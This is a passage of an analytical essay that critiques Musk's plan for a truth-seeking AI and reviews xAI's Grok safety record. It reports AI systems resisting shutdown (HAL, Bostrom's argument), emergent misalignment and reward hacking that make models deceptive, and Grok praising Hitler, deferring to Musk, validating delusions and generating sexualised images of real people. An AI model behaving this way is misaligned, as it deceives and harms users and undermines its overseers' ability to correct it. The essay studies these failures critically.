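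Musk counts it in his plan's favour that an AI needs to exist in order to reach its goal. This is another problem, because Bostrom expects an AI to resist shutdown for the same reason.

### 3. More interesting than rocks

At xAI's launch, Musk said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids combined. He told Patel that Mars was "kind of boring" next to Earth, and that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity turned out.

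Alexander answered that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles, then run simulations. Even if it began by watching happy people, it would eventually learn all it could from them. He noted that scientists have raised colonies of contented rats and then gone back to less pleasant experiments.

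Patel gave the example of chimpanzees, saying that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. According to a summary by 虎嗅网, he returned to the comparison in October 2026, telling Isaacson that a superintelligence might treat people like chimpanzees in a reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them.

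The comparison with chimpanzees weakens Musk's argument. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people have cleared their forests and hunted them. Curiosity also led American laboratories to infect them with hepatitis for decades, because their similarity to humans made the experiments informative. Concern for the animals helped end those experiments.

Patel then asked whether humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that an AI that wiped out humanity would gain a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose the chance to see how humans might develop. This is his strongest point in the interview, because humanity uses a tiny share of the matter and energy in the solar system, and nobody could rerun its history once it was gone.

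But Patel suggested that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot, and Mowshowitz makes the same objection. Musk compares humans with rocks and identical robots, but an AI aiming for the most interesting universe possible would compare them with everything else it could make. Yudkowsky and Soares add that "happy, healthy, free humans" are not an efficient way to produce truths. Musk's reply gives an AI some reason to keep a sample of humanity, but much less reason to keep eight billion people or to let them live as they like.

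### 4. Physicists who served dictators

Patel observed that Nazi and Soviet physicists had made real discoveries, and that nobody would have wanted them to gain more and more power because of it. Musk said that most of them must have been very truth-seeking to make their work function, and that being stuck in a system "doesn't mean you believe in that system". He gave the example of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row for saying he only wanted to go to the moon. Patel replied that von Braun then helped the Nazis anyway, and called the physicist Werner Heisenberg "an enthusiastic Nazi".

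Both men had the history partly wrong. The Gestapo arrested von Braun in March 1944 and released him after about two weeks, and no court sentenced him to death. He belonged to the Nazi Party and the SS, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building his V-2 rockets. Heisenberg worked on Germany's wartime nuclear programme but never joined the party, and an SS newspaper attacked him in 1937.

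The premise still fails after the corrections and Musk's reply. If physicists did excellent work for regimes they did not believe in, then someone can do excellent physics while serving almost any aim. An AI in the same position would do good science for whoever controlled it. Musk could have cited Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and became the country's best-known dissident. A habit of facing facts may sometimes extend from physics to politics, but most of Sakharov's colleagues kept working.

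Alexander suggests a more promising way for truth-seeking to lead to morality. People who held mostly good moral principles but accepted slavery eventually noticed the contradiction and came to reject it. A very capable reasoner might improve its values in the same way, but it would need some good principles to start with, so someone would have to choose them and build them in.

### 5. HAL and the danger of forced lies

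Musk avoids that route because he distrusts attempts to program morality. At xAI's launch he asked whose morality it would be. He also warned of an "inversion problem", in which the morality flips into its opposite, as NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports. This problem is popularly called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games.

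Alexander sympathised with the first worry and found it creepy to build one culture's morality into an AI. He saw little evidence for the second, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and the chatbot opposed it. He added that if training tended to produce opposites, training for curiosity would risk an AI that preferred boring moon rocks to people.

Musk still chooses values for Grok. He told Patel that he would say to it, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness," which is a moral instruction based on his own values.

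He also thinks that making an AI politically correct is dangerous in itself. By this he means making it say things it does not believe, or giving it incompatible axioms, and he told Patel that it could make the AI "go insane and do terrible things". He draws the lesson "don't make the AI lie" from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, and also to keep them from learning about it, so it decided to deliver them dead.

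Mowshowitz draws a different lesson, that HAL followed its orders literally instead of doing what people wanted. Arthur C. Clarke's novel is closer to Musk's reading, since in it HAL breaks down from the strain of concealing the truth from the crew. But HAL turns to killing in the novel when it faces disconnection, which is the danger Bostrom worries about. HAL is fictional, so none of this shows how real models behave.

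### Emergent misalignment

The closest evidence comes from experiments that began in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. The code in each answer had security holes that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. When the team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, up from none, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026). The model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The share of misaligned answers rose to 65% when the questions were formatted like a coding task, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

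In the controls, training on secure code written in reply to the same requests had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. So the model was learning from the code and also from what the answers implied about whoever gave them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested false answers more directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers from every field caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model.

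Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested honesty by comparing what a model said when asked neutrally with what it said under pressure, for instance while selling a product it had acknowledged was harmful. On one such test, a small Llama model scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct maths and 34.3 after training on wrong maths. But wrong maths had the opposite effect on another part of the test, and on a separate measure of deception, training on severely insecure code left the model about as deceptive as before (26.8%, against 26.9% originally).

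These experiments support Musk's 2023 concern about training AI to lie. They show that training a model to give bad answers in one narrow area can damage its honesty and apparent values in other areas.

The evidence supports his explanation less well. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to kinds of character. The most important was a "toxic persona", active when the model reads the words of morally dubious people. Strengthening that pattern made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made a malicious one behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four other models to web pages about villains and domination. The model apparently picks up the sort of character who would give such answers and then plays that character everywhere. That explanation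 requires neither contradictory axioms nor moral training. If moral training created the evil double, a model without it should be harder to corrupt, but Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

None of these experiments trained a model to be politically correct. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* comes closest to Musk's complaint. It argues that models which learn to deny having inner states may become less honest about other things, but it argues this by analogy with Betley's result. Tact and refusal may be much less harmful than secret sabotage. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became more misaligned, but those told that the cheating was acceptable scored about as well as models that had never cheated. A company that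 openly tells its model to stay out of an argument may therefore run a smaller risk than Musk suggests.

Such framing has limits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that said it did this. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had generated the wrong answers used in training, and to 21.6% if another model had generated them.

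Another of their results is awkward for Musk. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt calling it evil, a method that reduces misalignment once the prompt is removed. When they then tried the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", the misaligned answers returned, and a prompt about not being afraid to offend the politically correct produced especially many. Neither prompt had this effect on an unmodified GPT-4.1. Telling a model to seek truth seems harmless if the model is sound, but it did not stop a model trained on insecure code from giving misaligned answers.

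The research also supports Patel's worry about reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems, and it became more deceptive, though it showed no general malice. Every leading company trains models for results in this way. Patel told Musk that xAI had scaled up such training more than anyone else, and Musk answered, "For now." If forced lying is the danger, ordinary training for results deserves at least as much of Musk's attention as political correctness.

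### If humans cannot keep control

Musk stresses an AI's values because he expects humans to lose control of it. He told Patel that if there were a million times more machine intelligence than human intelligence, "it would be foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". In July 2026 he doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI*.

Musk's picture of a good outcome is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science-fiction novels. Hugely intelligent AIs called Minds run it, and its people have everything they want but little say in anything important. Mowshowitz calls this fairly dystopian by Musk's own standards, because with rare exceptions the humans' lives are irrelevant. The novels also assume that the Minds look after people because they care about them, and Musk's argument has trouble explaining why a truth-seeking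 AI would care.

Alexander would start with AI that follows orders. If Musk told an obedient AI to be maximally curious and it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop, but an AI built for curiosity above all else would have no reason to listen. Musk could answer that AI will stop obeying people once it is far enough ahead of them in intelligence, and that until then its obedience would give its owner the kind of power Musk founded OpenAI to prevent. But he would exercise much of that power himself by choosing the curious AI's goal, and he could not change that goal afterwards.

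Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the choice and says governments could ban developing superintelligence by international agreement. He admits this will not happen by default, but people can press their representatives for it, and he sees no better option. Musk thinks nobody can stop the race, and he may be right that a ban is unlikely. But his own plan also rests on what he calls "only probabilities", and he could still try it if efforts to agree a ban failed. Someone who believes humans cannot control a superintelligence has more reason than most people to want governments to try for a ban.

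## Grok's record and xAI's safety practices

xAI has been trying to build a truth-seeking AI since 2023, so its Grok models are the best available test of Musk's plan. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, he called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Grok is far from superintelligent, so its record cannot settle whether a truth-seeking superintelligence would spare humanity. But it can show how well xAI controls what its models say, and who decides what they treat as true.

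### Steering Grok by instructions

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour by training the model further, which is slow and expensive, or by editing its system prompt, which takes minutes. Most of Grok's public failures in 2025 involved the system prompt.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated posts on X, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who was born there, has often promoted the false claim that white farmers face a genocide. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that required it to give a particular response on a political topic, but did not name the person responsible. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for adding an unapproved instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

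After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok around the clock. The measures were sensible, because one person with access had been able to change what Grok told people all over X. Users caught the change within hours only because it also affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. They would have had more trouble noticing an instruction limited to questions about the country.

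On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in a 1992 video game. xAI deleted the instruction and paused Grok's replies that evening.

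Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. But some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI later instead blamed an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought back old instructions telling Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours.

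xAI's account fits the timing, and an instruction to match the tone of a thread would help explain why hateful threads got hateful replies. It also makes Musk's version look incomplete, since the company had told Grok to be compliant in this way. But neither set of instructions mentioned Hitler, so the model must have learned that character in training. Musk more or less conceded this on 12 July. In posts quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying model, before a company shapes it into an assistant.

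An instruction's effect depends on what the model has already learned. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, for example, the same prompt had different effects on two versions of GPT-4.1. The condition that claims be "well substantiated" could not help much if Grok was bad at judging whether they were.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon found it doing something that no known instruction had told it to do. When they asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour and published xAI's explanation. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt saying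 that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

This is a worse sign for Musk's plan than the May incident because it happened without tampering. A model can learn in training to defer to its owner, and an instruction to be independent may only partly suppress that habit. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, or questions written to trick the model.

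### Who decides what Grok treats as true

In June 2025, Grok's reply to a user was that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Most research on the period supported the claim about deaths. Musk called the answer "objectively false", said Grok was parroting the legacy media, and promised to work on it. A few days later he proposed using Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting errors and filling gaps, and then training a new model on the result.

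Musk intervened again on 10 July, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. He wrote, "Will fix in the morning." By the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, one of Musk's long-standing concerns. Which threat is biggest is a matter of opinion, so the change did not correct a factual error.

The New York Times, which reported that exchange, measured the wider effect of xAI's instructions in September 2025. It put 41 political questions, written by the polling organisation NORC, to Grok under successive versions of the instructions and compared thousands of answers. By 11 July the updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But xAI's control was not very precise, and the updates moved Grok to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as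 abortion and discrimination.

Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left is fair. Many studies have found such a lean, and a company that corrected it would be making its model more neutral. In November 2025 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, gave several models 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same political topics from opposite sides, and used its own model to grade whether they treated both sides alike. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and well above OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%. A model can do well on this test and still have drifted right on the Times's questions, because a model that helps both sides equally may still give its own opinion when asked.

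xAI's own figure is less flattering. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a bias rate of 20.4%, for framing facts in favour of one side of a contentious issue or offering opinions where the model should stay neutral. There are no figures for rivals beside it, and the company left the measure out of its report on Grok 4.6 a month later. Its marketing has been more confident. A spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence", and the outlet described a contested question to which Grok answered "No" while Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT declined to give a yes or no. A blunt answer can be more useful than an evasive one, but it is no more likely to be true.

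### Accuracy

Many people on X ask Grok whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied about 1.7 million such requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity. They compared the bots' verdicts on a sample of 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. When the researchers queried Grok's models directly instead of through the bot on X, the models agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. So part of the weakness seems to lie in how xAI set up the bot, which would be easier to fix than a flaw in the model.

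Newer Grok models do well on honesty tests, though xAI ran these tests itself. Grok 4.5 made unsupported or invented claims in 0.98% of answers to factual questions, compared with 1.14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Another test checked whether coding agents had done the work they reported. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. But Grok 4.6's rate of invented claims on the factual questions rose to 1.7%, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which put it behind GPT-5.5.

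gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta* also reports a record-low rate of invented claims for that earlier model, but points out that a model can lower its rate by declining to answer when unsure. That is often the honest thing to do, though it also costs the model some correct answers.

In a study called "AI Psychosis in Context", researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five models long conversations in which a user's delusions grew worse, and judged how each model continued. Grok 4.1 Fast came last for safety, behind GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, according to Rude Vulture's *Elon Owned AI Chatbot Grok Crowned King of AI Psychosis*. The Guardian (2026) reported that Grok was "extremely validating" of the delusions and often added new material to them.

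### The lying test

xAI measures honesty mainly with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that makes the same comparison as Hu and colleagues did, between neutral answers and answers under pressure. A model that sincerely states a falsehood passes.

In August 2025, xAI set itself the limit that models must have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" to be released. The table compares xAI's results with that limit. The figures for Grok 4 and 4.1 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, and the figure for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

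| Model | Date of report | Test | Dishonesty rate | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

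A limit of one in two is very loose for a company whose founder says that forcing an AI to lie makes it dangerous. xAI still released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded that limit, saying it was a programming tool and not a general assistant. Grok 4.1 was more dishonest than Grok 4 and more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

The rate fell from nearly half to under 1%, but xAI changed the test in between. It switched to a modified version of MASK in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), and the version used for Grok 4.5 no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That correction is reasonable, since speaking in character is not lying. Some of the improvement may be real, because xAI says it now penalises deception during training, with another model judging how serious it is. Nobody can tell how much without scores for an old and a new model on the same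 test, which the reports on Grok 4.5 and 4.6 do not include.

These low scores were also for models that most Grok users were not yet using. When SpaceXAI published the scores, it was selling both models to programmers and businesses and planned to add them to X and its consumer apps later.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women who had not agreed to it, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's X had once sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group counted some images of people in swimwear as sexualised and did not establish who had consented, so not all of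 these images were abusive. The New York Times gave a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

xAI first restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026, which left the abuse available for a fee. Five days later it said that it would stop Grok on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. That could be true and still miss the point, because an image can sexualise a child without nudity. The fix was also incomplete. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the changes, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, in many cases after they had warned it that the person did not consent.

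Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February. In the newest case, New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has yet tested those allegations.

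This episode shows a gap in the truth-seeking argument that the posts about Hitler do not. Even a perfectly honest and accurate model could have made every one of these images, because making them required no false beliefs or lies to the user. Preventing them requires concern for the person in the photograph, or at least a rule that protects them. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 complied with 0% of requests in xAI's child-safety tests, but both models produce text, so the result is little evidence of how safe xAI's image tools are.

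Grok's failures went beyond images. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment*, published in January 2026, rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable". The group, which reviews technology for families, found that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers and produced dangerous content even in its "Kids Mode".

### xAI's safety framework and model reports

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the results that would stop a release, and model cards that give the results for each model. xAI was late to publish both. Its *RMF Draft* (2025), released in February, left the limits for malicious use to a future version. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*) and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

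The finished framework was most concrete about weapons. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) promised that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and described filters that block help with key steps towards a weapon. It gave much less detail on loss of control, the danger that Musk has warned about since 2014. The only numerical limit there was on MASK, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A model could answer every question honestly in a test and still resist shutdown. The framework also called exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

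The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks, requires a full assessment at least once a year and says the company will proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable (xAI, 2026). But it no longer mentions MASK or gives any numerical limits, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has exceeded them. In its report on Grok 4.6, xAI still says that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, without giving the thresholds.

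Outside graders have ranked xAI low. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Musk once funded, gave it a D for safety, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind. The same month, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, tied for last with the image company Midjourney. Both grades predate xAI's newer framework and the longer model cards of 2026.

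### "Everyone's job"

In February 2026, as several of xAI's co-founders and engineers were leaving, former employees told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. One said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. The former employees spoke anonymously and may have had grievances against the company.

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, has since made similar claims under his own name. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, days before SpaceX listed its shares. He alleges that xAI fired him for objecting that it did not make safety a priority, and says he had worried about Grok inciting discrimination and spreading information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) adds that Kim worked on reassessing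 Grok's political bias after the Hitler posts.

Musk answered the February reports by saying that safety was everyone's job and that xAI did not need a separate, powerless department to reassure outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's prominent team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products.

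But a company can fix a powerless safety department by giving it power. An engineer whose main task is to ship a model by Friday is badly placed to argue for delaying it, and testing a model for deception or help with weapons takes specialists. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, works differently. It had a vice-president for flight reliability for years, and it needs a government licence to launch. xAI's own framework also departs from Musk's answer by assigning named risks to "risk owners". And if everyone is responsible for safety, xAI has to listen when an employee raises a concern, which Kim and New Mexico say it failed to do.

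Musk seems to have paid little attention to xAI's safety reports. At the OpenAI trial in spring 2026, he testified that he did not know what safety cards were. The term may have confused him, since xAI calls them model cards. But xAI had published one for Grok 4.20 only weeks earlier, and companies usually use these reports to tell the public what their safety tests found.

The reporting has improved since SpaceX took over. Grok 4.5 went on public sale on 9 July 2026 without a model card (Park, 2026, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*), but the card followed within a week instead of six. The company also gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without its safeguards to check its hacking abilities. In the company's own hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of risky or harmful requests, against 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused none of the legitimate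 ones. However, on a public set of attacks meant to bypass safeguards, its failure rate was 3.9%, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

In September the company released Grok 4.7 with what it called an "entirely new safeguard stack". SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky requests on an updated hacking test. The announcement gives no figure for honesty.
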